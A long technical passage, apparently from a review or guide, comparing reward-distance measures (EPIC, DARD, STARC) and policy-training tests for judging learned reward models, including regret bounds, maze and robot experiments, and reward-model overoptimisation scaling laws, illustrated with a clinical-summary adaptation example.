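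After subtracting the averages, the true scores are −1, 0 and 1, model B's are −1, 1 and 0, and model C's are 0, −1 and 1. Both models' scores have a correlation of 0.5 with the true scores, so both EPIC distances are √(0.5/2) = 0.5. The two models therefore have the same accuracy and the same EPIC distance, but they produce different policies. The policy that maximises model B's score always writes reply 2 and earns 1, a regret of 1. The policy that maximises model C's score always writes reply 3 and earns 2, a regret of 0.

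How much this matters depends on how hard the policy optimises. If the starting policy writes the three replies equally often, the tilting formula gives these average true scores:

| Strength of KL penalty, β | Trained on true scores | Trained on model B | Trained on model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.07 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| 1 | 1.58 | 1.15 | 1.42 |
| 0.1 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

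Under light optimization pressure, both models give about half the gain available from the true scores. In general, as the KL limit approaches zero, the share of the possible gain that a reward model delivers approaches its correlation ρ with the true reward. This correlation equals 1 − 2 × (EPIC distance)², so a distance of 0.5 means half the gain. Under strong pressure, the outcome depends on which reply has the highest score, which the correlation does little to predict. Model B improves the policy at first, but the whole gain is lost as pressure increases.

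### The regret theorem

Gleave and colleagues do prove a guarantee for policies at full optimisation. Take a task with finitely many situations and actions, and compare the policy that is best for the true reward R with the policy that is best for the learned one. Then

regret ≤ 16 × K × ‖R‖ × (EPIC distance) / (1 − γ)

where ‖R‖ is the root mean square of the true reward over the coverage distribution. As the distance goes to zero, so does the regret, and this is true for any dynamics that satisfy the condition on K.

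K measures how well the coverage distribution covers the transitions the two best policies make. For every transition and time step, K times the transition's probability under the coverage distribution must be at least its probability under each policy. If one of the policies is certain to make some transition at step 5, and that transition has probability 1 in 1,000 under the coverage distribution, K is at least 1,000. If the coverage distribution omits the transition, no K exists and the theorem doesn't apply. A uniform distribution always works, with K at most the number of actions times the square of the number of situations, which is 40,000 for 4 actions and 100 situations.

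The factor of 16 is the product of factors from three steps. The difference between the two rewards can add an error to the comparison once for each policy, which gives a factor of 2. Converting the EPIC distance into an average difference between rewards gives another 2. Canonical rewards can be up to four times as large as the originals, which gives 4. The bounds used in all three steps are usually loose.

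The three-reply example shows how loose the bound can be. Each policy always writes the same reply, and the coverage distribution gives each reply a probability of one third, so K is 3. The norm is √((0 + 1 + 4)/3) = 1.29, and γ is 0. The theorem therefore bounds the regret by 16 × 3 × 1.29 × 0.5, or about 31, although no policy can lose more than 2. The bound also changes when a constant is added to every true score, which has no effect on the problem. If the true scores were 100, 101 and 102, the bound would be about 2,400. Using the centred scores and dropping the factor of 4, which the proof allows, lowers the bound to 4.9, but that is still too high to help choose between models B and C.

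For language models, the main problem is the size of K. If the coverage distribution produces the reward model's highest-scoring reply only once in a billion samples, K is at least a billion. K is the worst case of the kind of ratio that the factor C averages in Tang and colleagues' bound. The theorem also gives only an upper limit on regret, so a large distance doesn't prove that a policy will be bad. Gleave and colleagues point out that no reward distance can give a lower limit on regret in every environment, since all policies do equally well in an environment where actions have no effect.

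### Rewards learned with the wall in one place

The main test of EPIC on learned rewards is a maze in which a point must get around a wall to reach a goal. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) introduced the idea of moving the wall between training and testing. Gleave and colleagues learned rewards in the original maze, measured their distance from the true reward there, and then trained new policies on each reward in both mazes. The change is severe because a policy suited to the original maze runs straight into the moved wall.

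They learned the rewards in four ways, always with data generated from the true reward. Regression fits the reward's values directly. The preference method learns from comparisons of two short stretches of movement, much as a language reward model learns from pairs of replies. The other two methods are versions of adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which learns from an expert's demonstrations. A generator policy is trained to imitate the expert while a second network learns to tell the two apart, and the reward is taken from that second network. In one version the reward can depend only on the situation, while in the other it can also depend on the action.

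For each reward, Gleave and colleagues trained policies from scratch with PPO, using nine random seeds. Returns are measured with the true reward, so less negative is better. The EPIC distances use three coverage distributions: transitions from a random policy, from an expert, and from a mixture that switches between the two with 5% probability at each step.

| Reward | Distance, random | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture | Return, original maze | Return, moved wall |
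|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, situation only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, situation and action | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

Policies were good when the distance was small and bad when it was large, including in the maze where nobody had measured the distance. The four learned rewards ranked in the same order under all three coverage distributions. Gleave and colleagues also computed the distance and the regret at intermediate stages of reward training, and the two curves followed each other closely.

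The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table, because the four rewards fall into two groups, very good and very bad. Within the good group, the distance did not predict how the policies would rank in the moved-wall maze. The preference reward was about twice as far from the true reward as the regression reward, yet it gave a better policy, with 95% intervals that don't overlap. It even gave a better policy than training on the true reward, which has more to do with PPO than with the rewards. This experiment is little help to a team choosing among several decent reward models.

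The AIRL results show that a reward can look good when judged by the policy trained alongside it and still fail to train a new one. In the original maze, the generator policies that AIRL trained along with its two rewards did about as well as policies trained on the true reward, with returns of −5.4 and −5.1. Yet fresh policies trained on the finished rewards failed badly in the same maze. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the rewards are reasonable on the movements the generator makes but not on the different movements of a policy that starts from scratch. A language reward model refitted during training only on the current policy's outputs could have the same weakness.

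Other researchers have had better luck with AIRL, so the method may not be the cause of the failure. The 2017 work found that an AIRL reward based only on the situation did guide policies to the goal after the wall moved, while a reward that also depended on actions led them along the old, now blocked route. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports consistently good transfer in the maze when soft actor-critic, a different reinforcement-learning algorithm, trains the new policy. It treats the reward as learned only after 4 million steps. Gleave and colleagues ran AIRL for 1 million, but they were testing distances, and bad rewards are as useful as good ones for that.

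### A reward that passes almost everywhere

Gleave and colleagues also built a reward function, Mirage, to defeat their own method. Mirage equals the true reward everywhere except near one spot far from the goal, on the other side of the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. Policies trained on Mirage had returns of −30.4 in the original maze and −29.1 with the wall moved, as bad as those from the worst learned reward.

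With the expert's movements as the coverage distribution, the EPIC distance between Mirage and the true reward is 0.00005, no more than the estimation error from comparing the true reward with itself. With random movements it is 0.017, about half the regression reward's distance. The expert has no reason to go near the spot where Mirage is wrong, and a random policy seldom gets that far. Only a mixture of expert and random movements reveals the fault, with a distance of 0.397, because the expert's moves often carry the point around the wall and the random moves then take it off course.

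The allergy example works the same way. The 0.44 above assumes that the rated summaries include the faulty ones in their true proportion. If doctors rated 200 randomly chosen summaries, there would be a 13% chance that none of them omitted the allergies, and the measured distance would be 0. Gleave and colleagues say that any black-box test, including training a policy, can predict only what happens on the transitions it visits. Training has an advantage here because it pushes the policy toward high scores, which is how the policy in the maze reached the mirage, whereas a coverage distribution includes the mirage only if its designer has included that area.

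Too narrow a coverage distribution can also reverse the ranking of ordinary rewards. When Gleave and colleagues confined a random policy to a tiny square that excluded the goal, the regression reward had a distance of 0.705, worse than the state-action AIRL reward at 0.558. Comparing reward models only on source data runs a similar risk in domain adaptation.

Broadening the distribution without limit doesn't solve the problem either. One of their tests sampled each transition's start and end states independently, so most moves were physically impossible. The regression reward's distance rose to 0.398, although its ranking did not change. They advise covering all plausible transitions and leaving out the impossible ones, which also keeps K small.

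### Image-text rewards, and a smooth distance with an abrupt outcome

In most tasks nobody can write down the true reward as a formula, but people can often say whether an attempt succeeded. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used EPIC in this situation. Their reward model was CLIP, a network that measures how well an image matches a piece of text. They rewarded a simulated humanoid robot for how well rendered images of it matched the phrase "a humanoid robot kneeling", without training CLIP on the task.

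A reward that depends only on the situation reached has an especially simple canonical form, which subtracts one overall average. Correlation ignores constants, so EPIC reduces to the plain correlation between CLIP's scores and the success labels. With labels of 1 for kneeling and 0 for anything else,

ρ = √(p(1 − p)) × (average score of successes − average score of failures) / σ

where p is the share of successes among the images and σ is the standard deviation of CLIP's scores. If 30% of the images show kneeling, and successes score one standard deviation higher on average than failures, then ρ is 0.46 and the distance 0.52. The calculation needs only the sort of label that an outcome reward model trains on.

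Rocamonde and colleagues compared four CLIP models of increasing size on the kneeling task. The EPIC distance to the human labels fell almost linearly with the logarithm of model size. The robot's success rate, however, was 0% with the three smaller models and 100% with the largest, over two seeds. A human rater counted an episode as successful if the robot knelt for at least half of it. The distance therefore ordered the models correctly, but it didn't show how small it had to be before a policy would learn to kneel.

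The choice of images favoured the largest model, because they came from stages of a training run that used that model as the reward. They may not include any strange postures the robot would have adopted with a smaller CLIP model as the reward. One of the paper's authors also labelled the images. The comparison is still useful because it tests the distance against policies for several versions of one reward model, which is similar to a team's choice between adaptation methods.

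*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a larger and more recent comparison, is less encouraging. It studies four methods that improve a reward function over repeated rounds, and after each round it measures the EPIC distance between the best reward so far and the benchmark's own reward. The rewards didn't get any closer to the benchmark's over the rounds, and closeness didn't predict the resulting policies' scores. If the distance were useful, its rank correlation with score would be strongly negative, but it was −0.08 on a set of robot-arm tasks and +0.08 on a set of simulated-body tasks. On individual tasks it was as low as −0.4 and as high as +0.4.

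Two features of that comparison may explain part of the result. Its coverage distribution was 1,024 transitions from a competent policy, the kind of coverage under which Mirage appeared perfect. It also used the benchmark score to judge rewards, and many different rewards can lead a policy to the same successful behaviour. The finding is consistent with the theorem, since a large EPIC distance doesn't imply large regret. But it is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use the distance to rank candidate rewards, and it is based on far more rewards than the maze experiment.

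### What EPIC needs in the target conditions

EPIC works well when the true reward exists as a formula or a program. In *Skill-Based Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Reward Matching*, Adeniji, Xie and Abbeel (2022) had a robot arm practise many skills before giving it a task, which also produced a learned reward for each skill. They picked the skill whose reward had the smallest EPIC distance from the task's reward. On a reaching task, this skill scored 95.9 without any trial in the environment, compared with 85.0 for trying ten random skills and 16.7 for a skill picked at random. They acknowledge that the method requires access to the task's reward function.

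The hospital's company has no such function. Each of the doctors' 200 comparisons gives the order of two summaries but not the values that a Pearson correlation needs. The doctors could instead rate summaries out of 10, with several for each note so that the company can subtract the note's average. The company could then compute an EPIC distance and find large errors that count the same as any other error in accuracy. But this would take more of the doctors' time, and their ratings would have to be consistent across summaries. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, recommends reward distances for evaluation without policy training when a dataset contains true rewards. Domain adaptation usually lacks such a dataset. Later distances such as DARD and STARC change the canonical form or the guarantee, but they also compare one reward with another.

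A stand-in could replace the missing true reward if the company trusted it on clinical notes. Gleave and colleagues suggest training one on a large set of human data and using it to judge models trained on less. But the company doesn't have a large set of labels for clinical notes, and if it did, it would hardly need to adapt the news model. Distance from a stand-in trained on news would measure how far the adapted model had moved from the editors' preferences, and successful adaptation might well increase that distance. Gleave and colleagues also propose comparing reward models with one another when no true reward exists, because they argue that a large group of similar models is more likely to be right. That argument is weak for four models adapted from the same 20,000 news pairs, since all four may have inherited the same bias toward brevity.

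Even with perfect ratings, the company has to decide which summaries the doctors should rate. Summaries by the starting policy are easy to collect, but they include few of the outputs that a trained policy will produce. Summaries by a policy trained on the adapted reward model would be the right ones to rate, but producing them requires the training run that EPIC is meant to avoid.

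## Later reward distances and the dispute over their guarantees

EPIC averages over impossible transitions, such as a home robot teleporting across a room, so a learned reward has to score steps unlike its training data. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, by Blake Wulfe and colleagues, proposes the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), which mostly avoids such steps. STARC is a later family of distances whose inventors argue that EPIC's regret theorem doesn't guarantee what people care about.

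### DARD and its model of the environment

DARD keeps both of EPIC's steps and changes only where the next situations come from:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)]

S′ and S″ are situations that a random action A can lead to from s and s′ respectively. A transition model, either a simulator or a network trained to predict the next situation, supplies both. Shaping R with a potential Φ changes the three averages by a total of Φ(s) − γΦ(s′), which cancels the shaping exactly. This holds for any transition model, so even an inaccurate one can't make two equivalent rewards look different. In the last term, the reward model has to score a step from S′ to S″ that may still be impossible. Wulfe and colleagues accept this because such steps are much closer to real ones than the steps EPIC scores.

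They tested DARD in two simulated tasks. In Bouncing Balls, an agent steers to a goal while avoiding moving balls, and in Reacher, a robot arm reaches for a target. For each reward, they measured its distance from the true reward, trained policies with PPO on five random seeds, and scored the policies with the true reward. The distances below use transitions from random actions.

| Reward | Balls: DARD | Balls: EPIC | Balls: return | Reacher: DARD | Reacher: EPIC | Reacher: return |
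|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 9.6 | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| Shaped | 0 | 0 | 12.0 | 0 | 0 | 78.4 |
| Shaped, with noise on impossible steps | 0 | 0.642 | 12.2 | 0 | 0.529 | 83.4 |
| Regression | 0.028 | 0.690 | 12.0 | 0.050 | 0.182 | 82.3 |
| Regression on shuffled steps | 0.012 | 0.014 | 11.9 | 0.031 | 0.027 | 80.4 |
| Preferences | 0.110 | 0.697 | 10.8 | 0.064 | 0.165 | 32.8 |

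In Bouncing Balls, EPIC puts the regression reward about as far from the true reward as an unrelated reward would be, although the regression reward trains an excellent policy. In Reacher, EPIC ranks the preference reward ahead of the regression reward, although the preference reward's policy earns less than half as much. This happens because EPIC queries the learned rewards on inputs unlike their training data. When Wulfe and colleagues trained the regression on randomly paired situations, which resemble EPIC's queries, its EPIC distance in Bouncing Balls fell from 0.690 to 0.014.

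DARD ranks the regression and preference rewards correctly in both tasks, but the size of the distance is a poor guide to how much return a policy loses. In Reacher, the return falls by 60% as the distance rises from 0.050 to 0.064, while in Bouncing Balls it falls by 10% as the distance rises from 0.028 to 0.110. The true reward also trains the worst policy in Bouncing Balls, probably because it is given only at the goal and PPO learns more easily from a shaped version. No distance that ignores shaping can detect this. The setup also favoured DARD, because one input to the Bouncing Balls reward networks was the squared distance between s and s′, a feature chosen to go wrong on impossible steps.

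DARD is less reliable when neighbouring steps earn nearly the same reward, because it subtracts the average reward of nearby steps and leaves little except the reward model's noise. In the point maze that Gleave and colleagues used, the regression reward had a DARD distance of 0.195 and an EPIC distance of 0.015. When Wulfe and colleagues made each time step five times longer, the DARD distance fell to 0.016. They had already lengthened the steps in Reacher for the same reason.

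DARD's main limitation is its assumption that the environment works the same way when the policy is in use as when the team measured the distance. DARD gives a distance of 0 to the reward that returns random noise on every impossible step. If new conditions make some of those steps possible, that reward is bad, and EPIC's distance of 0.642 was justified. A flawed transition model can also hide real differences between rewards. Wulfe and colleagues describe a driving model trained on so few collisions that it never predicts one. Two rewards that differ only over collisions may then look equivalent, unless the comparison data contains collisions. They offer no regret bound for DARD.

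### STARC: canonicalise, normalise, measure

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) defines a family of distances between reward functions and proves both upper and lower bounds on regret. Adam Gleave, the first author of the EPIC paper, is also an author of *STARC*, so the dispute is not between rival groups of researchers.

Skalse and colleagues start with a kind of harmless change that EPIC doesn't remove. Suppose switching on an unreliable heater warms the room 80% of the time. One reward gives 1 if the room ends up warm and 0 if it stays cold. Another gives 0.9 and 0.4. Both average 0.8 for switching on the heater, so replacing one with the other changes no policy's average return. They call this S′-redistribution. Skalse and Abate had earlier proved that, in a given environment, two rewards rank all policies identically if and only if they differ by positive scaling, shaping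 and S′-redistribution.

A STARC distance therefore has three steps. The canonical form removes shaping and redistribution, dividing by a norm removes the scale, and another norm (or something equivalent to one up to constant factors) measures how far apart the results are. The main example of a canonical form is value-adjusted levelling:

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

S′ is the next situation that action a actually leads to, and V(s) is the average return from s under some fixed policy, such as one that acts at random. The output is the same for every s′ because the formula averages over where the action leads.

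In a simple example, switching a heater on makes the room warm by the next step, leaving it off makes the room cold, and every step that ends warm earns 1. Let γ be 0.9, and let the fixed policy choose between on and off with equal probability. Half its steps end warm, so V is 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5 in either room. The canonical reward for switching on is 1 − 5 + 0.9 × 5 = 0.5, and for leaving it off it is −0.5. Now shape the reward with a potential of 2 for a warm room and 0 for a cold one. Switching on in a cold room now earns 2.8, and V in a warm room falls to 3. The canonical reward is still 2.8 − 5 + 0.9 × 3 = 0.5, and it is also unchanged in the other three cases. It measures how much better an action is than the fixed policy's average choice, which reinforcement-learning researchers call the advantage.

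The guarantees concern any change of policy that the learned reward approves of. Let J be a policy's average true return, and suppose that the learned reward rates policy π₂ at least as highly as policy π₁. Then

J(π₁) − J(π₂) ≤ U × (best J − worst J) × distance

for a constant U that depends on the environment and the chosen STARC distance. The lower bound says that for any two rewards there is at least one such pair of policies whose loss is at least L × (best J − worst J) × distance, for another positive constant L. A small distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case loss. Skalse and colleagues also prove that any other distance with both properties agrees with theirs up to constant factors. The proofs show only that U and L exist, so a team can't turn a measured distance into a predicted loss.

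One experiment tested 223 candidate measures on 49,152 pairs of rewards in randomly generated environments with 32 states and 4 actions. Regret here is the loss from following the learned reward's best policy, as a share of the range between the best and worst policies. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD, and 0.856 for value-adjusted levelling with the same norms. Using the L1 norm (the sum of absolute values) raised the correlation for value-adjusted levelling to 0.873. With matching norms, value-adjusted levelling beat EPIC's canonical form in 40 of 42 comparisons.

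Skalse and colleagues call the improvement noticeable, while *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* calls it marginal. It seems consistent, but the experiment used random rewards, whose values are as meaningful on impossible steps as on possible ones, so it didn't test the problem with learned rewards that motivated DARD. The choice of norm also mattered a lot. EPIC's canonical form had a correlation of only 0.052 with one pair of maximum-based norms.

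Estimating the distance from samples also introduces error. In a version of Reacher with hand-written rewards, the estimated distance between the true reward and a shaped copy of it was 0.90, although the real distance is 0. The estimate was 1.26 for a reward with a second, less valuable target, 1.38 for a random reward, and 1.71 for the exact opposite of the true reward, where the real distance is 2. The order is right, and Skalse and colleagues suggest that sampling noise pushes the values up. But someone who saw only the 0.90 would probably reject a good reward model.

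### Two definitions of regret

Gleave and colleagues proved an upper limit on regret for EPIC. Skalse and colleagues proved that, in any environment, EPIC gives no upper limit of the kind they define. Both theorems are correct, and a small invented game shows how they are compatible.

An agent repeatedly presses button A or button B, and either way a fair coin decides whether the next situation is heads or tails. The true reward gives 1 for A and −1 for B, and the learned reward gives the reverse. Both rewards also include the same random term, which is 10 if A is followed by heads or B by tails, and −10 otherwise. This term averages zero for either button, so it doesn't affect which policy is best. But it dominates the correlation between the two rewards, which is 99/101, so the EPIC distance is only 0.10. If the term is ±100 instead of ±10, the distance is 0.01. The best policy for the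 learned reward still always presses B, which is the worst possible behaviour under the true reward.

Value-adjusted levelling averages over the coin's outcomes, which removes the lottery. The two canonical rewards are exact opposites, so their distance under the L2 norm is 2, the maximum.

The EPIC theorem still holds because its limit on regret multiplies the distance by ‖R‖, the root mean square of the true reward. As the lottery grows, ‖R‖ rises and the distance falls, but their product stays at 1. With uniform coverage and a random start, the theorem limits regret to 32/(1 − γ), and the actual regret is 2/(1 − γ). Skalse and colleagues object that regret should be judged as a proportion of the range between the worst and best policies' returns. That range is also 2/(1 − γ), however large the lottery is. They are right that EPIC gives no limit on this proportion.

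The objection matters less when a team compares several reward models against one true reward. ‖R‖ is then fixed, so the regret must still go to zero as the EPIC distance does. Skalse and colleagues strengthen the theorem by extending it from the two best policies to any policy change that raises the expected learned reward, with a constant that doesn't depend on how the environment works. The theorem can't support a general threshold, such as treating any distance below 0.1 as safe, because 0.1 may mean a trivial error in one task and a complete reversal in another.

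STARC's lower limit is consistent with Gleave and colleagues' point that no single distance can give one in every environment, because STARC computes a separate distance for each environment. In an environment where actions have no effect, every reward's canonical form is zero, so all the distances are zero.

Two rewards can have a positive EPIC distance even if they favour the same policies in every environment. Skalse and colleagues give an example in which both rewards are nonzero only for one action in one state. One gives 1 if the action leads to X and a small positive amount if it leads to Y, and the other does the reverse. Both favour policies that take that action there more often, whatever the environment. DARD can also be positive for two rewards that differ only on impossible steps. This happens in a three-state loop where actions change nothing, because DARD's last term still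 evaluates the rewards on some of those steps.

STARC's worst case also differs from the regret that a training run produces. In the earlier three-reply example, with true scores of 0, 1 and 2, full optimisation loses 1 point on model B (scores 0, 2 and 1) and nothing on model C (scores 1, 0 and 2). Under Skalse and colleagues' definition the two models are equally bad, because each allows a change of policy that loses 1.5 points without lowering the model's score. For model B, the change is from always writing reply 3 to splitting evenly between replies 1 and 2, and for model C, it is from splitting evenly between replies 2 and 3 to always writing reply 1. The definition covers every change that doesn't lower the reward model's score, including many that an optimiser would never make. It suits someone who wants safety under any optimiser. A team that knows its optimiser and starting policy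 may care more about the difference between B and C.

### Choosing a distance for new conditions

If the team has a simulator of the target conditions, value-adjusted levelling in that simulator is the best-supported choice. It requires the true reward, a fixed policy to run, and an estimate of V for each of the two rewards, but no search for a better policy. It should also avoid the teleporting problem, because it scores only steps that the simulator produces. Skalse and colleagues didn't test it on learned rewards, however, and their Reacher estimates were noisy, so it is sensible to also measure the distance between the true reward and a shaped copy of it, and use that figure as the zero point. DARD has been more useful on learned rewards in experiments, but it has no regret bound and does poorly when time steps are short.

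Often nobody can write down how the target works, but a robot can still act in it and record what happens. Skalse and colleagues point out that this is enough, because value-adjusted levelling needs only samples of next situations. Those samples must come from the target, because rewards that are identical under source conditions can differ there. Suppose a team measures a distance in the source, where an unreliable heater works 80% of the time. One reward pays 1 if the heater works and 0 if it fails, and the other pays 0.9 and 0.4. Both pay 0.6 for leaving the heater off, and the room cools between decisions, so each decision stands alone. The team finds the two rewards identical, and both favour switching on, by 0.8 to 0.6. In a building where the heater works only half the time, switching on is worth 0.5 under the first reward and 0.65 under the second, so the first now favours leaving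 the heater off while the second still favours switching it on.

When the team can't take samples in the target, EPIC is the only one of the three with a guarantee that covers every environment. But EPIC needs the learned reward to be sensible on steps it never saw, which is the problem DARD was meant to solve. Training on shuffled steps fixed this in Wulfe and colleagues' experiments, and the policies were about as good. However, they could label any step with a formula, whereas people can't easily say how good an impossible step is.

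For a language model that writes one reply to each prompt, the choice hardly matters. DARD's and STARC's canonical forms then reduce, as EPIC's does, to subtracting each prompt's average score. If the company samples the same summaries for each method, DARD equals EPIC, and STARC with an L2 norm weighted by the same samples is exactly twice EPIC. The move from news articles to clinical notes changes the prompts, and none of the distances carries over from one set of prompts to another. (A model that holds a conversation or uses tools does have next situations, and for it the differences between the distances would matter again.)

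STARC's two-sided guarantee is also of little practical use here because it requires the norm to count every possible reply. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^940 possible replies of 200 tokens. A real calculation has to use a sample, so it can miss rare faults, as EPIC can.

Researchers seem to have made little use of these distances for language reward models. *Learning from Failures* (2025), which recovers reward models from the behaviour of language models, reports a metric called STARC, but it differs from the distance of that name. The metric is the mean squared error left after fitting the true scores to the learned ones with the best positive multiple and constant. For a positive correlation ρ, this equals the variance of the learned scores times (1 − ρ²), so it changes with their scale, which a reward distance is not supposed to do. A reward model with a correlation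 of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 2 gets 0.76, while one with a correlation of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5 gets 0.19, which counts as better because lower scores are better. The metric also uses one constant for all outputs, so it doesn't remove differences between prompts.

Recent robotics papers still report EPIC distances. *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds lower distances in each environment it tests after fine-tuning image-text reward models. *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (2025) reports distances of 0.47 to 0.54 on four simulated robot-arm tasks, against 0.56 to 0.71 for three other methods. A distance of 0.71 means the two rewards are unrelated. These distances are computed on transitions from a policy trained on expert demonstrations, so they may miss faults in states the expert doesn't visit.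 The method's distance is only 0.07 on a furniture-assembly task, but the reference there is a set of subtask labels similar to those the method learns from.

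## Training a policy against the reward model, and raising the pressure

Computing a reward distance requires the true reward or a stand-in that people trust on the new material, and the hospital's company has neither. It can still train a policy against its adapted reward model and have doctors rate the summaries. The ratings will depend on how far training moves the policy, because a reward model that produces better summaries than another after light optimisation can produce worse ones after heavy optimisation.

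### The protocol

A fair version of the test has six steps.

1. Fix the starting policy, the optimiser and its settings, and a set of prompts from the target conditions.
2. Train one policy on the adapted reward model, one on the unadapted reward model and, where it exists, one on the true reward.
3. Keep a copy of each policy at several levels of KL divergence from the starting policy.
4. Score every copy, and the starting policy, with a judge that played no part in training.
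5. Repeat with different random seeds, retraining the reward models as well as the policies.
6. Plot the judge's scores against KL divergence, with the spread between seeds.

The comparison includes the unadapted model because a reward model trained on news may already improve clinical summaries. Suppose doctors rate the starting policy at 4 out of 10, the policy trained on the unadapted model at 4.8, the one trained on the adapted model at 5.2, and one trained on the true reward at 6. Training on the adapted model achieves 60% of the possible gain, but training on the unadapted one already achieves 40%. Without the run on the true reward, the hospital would not know that 6 was possible.

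Every policy has to start from the same point, because a policy trained alongside a reward can do well even when training a new policy on the finished reward fails, as happened with AIRL in the maze.

Three reward models with three seeds each require nine PPO runs, or 13,500 GPU-hours at the rate given earlier. Saving copies of the policy during each run gives several levels of KL divergence without extra training, but a partly trained policy may not be the best possible at its KL divergence. For this reason, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained a separate policy to convergence for each strength of KL penalty. Doing the same with five strengths would take 45 runs, or 67,500 GPU-hours.

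Doctors' ratings are also expensive. If the ratings have a standard deviation of one point, doctors must rate about 800 summaries from each of two policies to detect a 0.1-point difference in average rating, or fewer if both policies summarise the same notes. They must repeat this at every level of KL divergence.

Best-of-n sampling is a cheaper first test because it only selects among existing outputs. The company can draw 64 summaries for each of 100 notes and have the doctors rate all 6,400 once. Those ratings work for every candidate reward model and every n up to 64. The usual estimate averages the doctors' rating of the top-scored summary over all subsets of n summaries from the pool. In a pool of four, for example, there are six pairs. The summary with the highest reward-model score ranks first in three pairs, the second-highest in two and the third-highest in one, so the best-of-2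 rating is 1/2 of the first summary's rating plus 1/3 of the second's and 1/6 of the third's. Larger pools can take a lot of compute. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste et al., 2023) used 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and generating and scoring them took about 700 GPU-hours.

### Good policies from bad rewards, and bad policies from good ones

The test can pass a bad reward model. In the example from Gleave and colleagues, the reward model that learned the order A, C, B instead of A, B, C passes as long as A is available. Held-out accuracy reveals the error, because the model gets one of the three comparisons wrong.

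Testing at several levels of optimisation pressure can also reveal this error, which Model C made in the earlier three-reply example. At full optimisation, its policy was as good as the one trained on the true scores. With a KL penalty of strength 1 it was worse, because the policy still wrote the lower-ranked replies some of the time and chose the wrong one of them too often. A team can also test for the error directly by removing the option the policy usually chooses, for example by using notes where its usual format can't work.

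A good reward model can also fail the test if the optimiser doesn't maximise it. The run against the true reward would usually expose this, but without one the company should at least check the reward model's own scores. If they barely rose, the optimiser failed and the doctors' ratings are little evidence about the reward model. If they rose a lot while the ratings fell, the reward model is at fault. This check can't detect a reward that is correct but hard to learn from, like the true reward in Bouncing Balls, which trained a worse policy than a shaped version of itself.

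### How hard best-of-n pushes

The protocol needs a measure of pressure. For best-of-n there is a formula, given earlier as log n − (n − 1)/n, and it has a short derivation. Rank all possible outputs by score, and let u be the share of the starting policy's outputs that score lower than a given one. Under the starting policy, u is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The highest of n draws has density n × u^(n−1), so that is also the ratio between the two policies' probabilities. The KL divergence is the average of its logarithm over the outputs that best-of-n picks:

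KL = log n + (n − 1) × (average of log u) = log n − (n − 1)/n

since log u averages −1/n over those picks. The result is 0.64 for n = 4, 4.5 for n = 256 and 10 for n = 60,000.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, showed that the formula for best-of-n KL divergence is an upper limit, although researchers had treated it as exact. The true value is lower when the n draws can include the same output more than once. If a policy answers yes or no with equal probability, for example, its KL divergence cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69, however large n is. If no output has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For 200-word summaries, each with a probability below one in a billion, the error at n = 256 is under 0.0002. For short answers, the true value can be far below the formula's.

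### A stand-in for the true reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, ran the first systematic experiments on the effects of rising optimisation pressure. Human ratings would have cost too much for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a fixed reward model with 6 billion parameters as a stand-in for the true reward. It labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, always marking the higher-scoring reply as better. They trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of those pairs, and optimised a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each one. Because the fixed model defined the true reward, they could measure it exactly for each result.

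The true reward rose at first and later fell. Two formulas fitted the curves, with d as the square root of the KL divergence and R as the gain in true reward over the starting policy:

best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × log d)

The values of α and β depend on the reward model and the optimiser. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so Gao and colleagues don't trust it near that point. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

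They think α reflects ordinary noise in the reward model, and β mostly results from the policy moving to outputs unlike the training data. Larger reward models had smaller β, so the same pressure did less harm. More training data also helped, but below about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were little better than chance. That is discouraging for a team with 200 labels from doctors, although these reward models started from a plain language model, not one already trained on 20,000 news pairs.

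Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so they advise against using KL divergence to compare pressure between optimisers. In experiments by Coste and colleagues, best-of-n reached a KL divergence of 8.4 and some PPO runs exceeded 150, though the two figures were calculated differently. When Gao and colleagues plotted the true reward against the reward model's score, the two optimisers looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning peaked somewhat higher. A company that uses best-of-n as a low-compute first test for PPO should therefore compare the two at the same reward model score.

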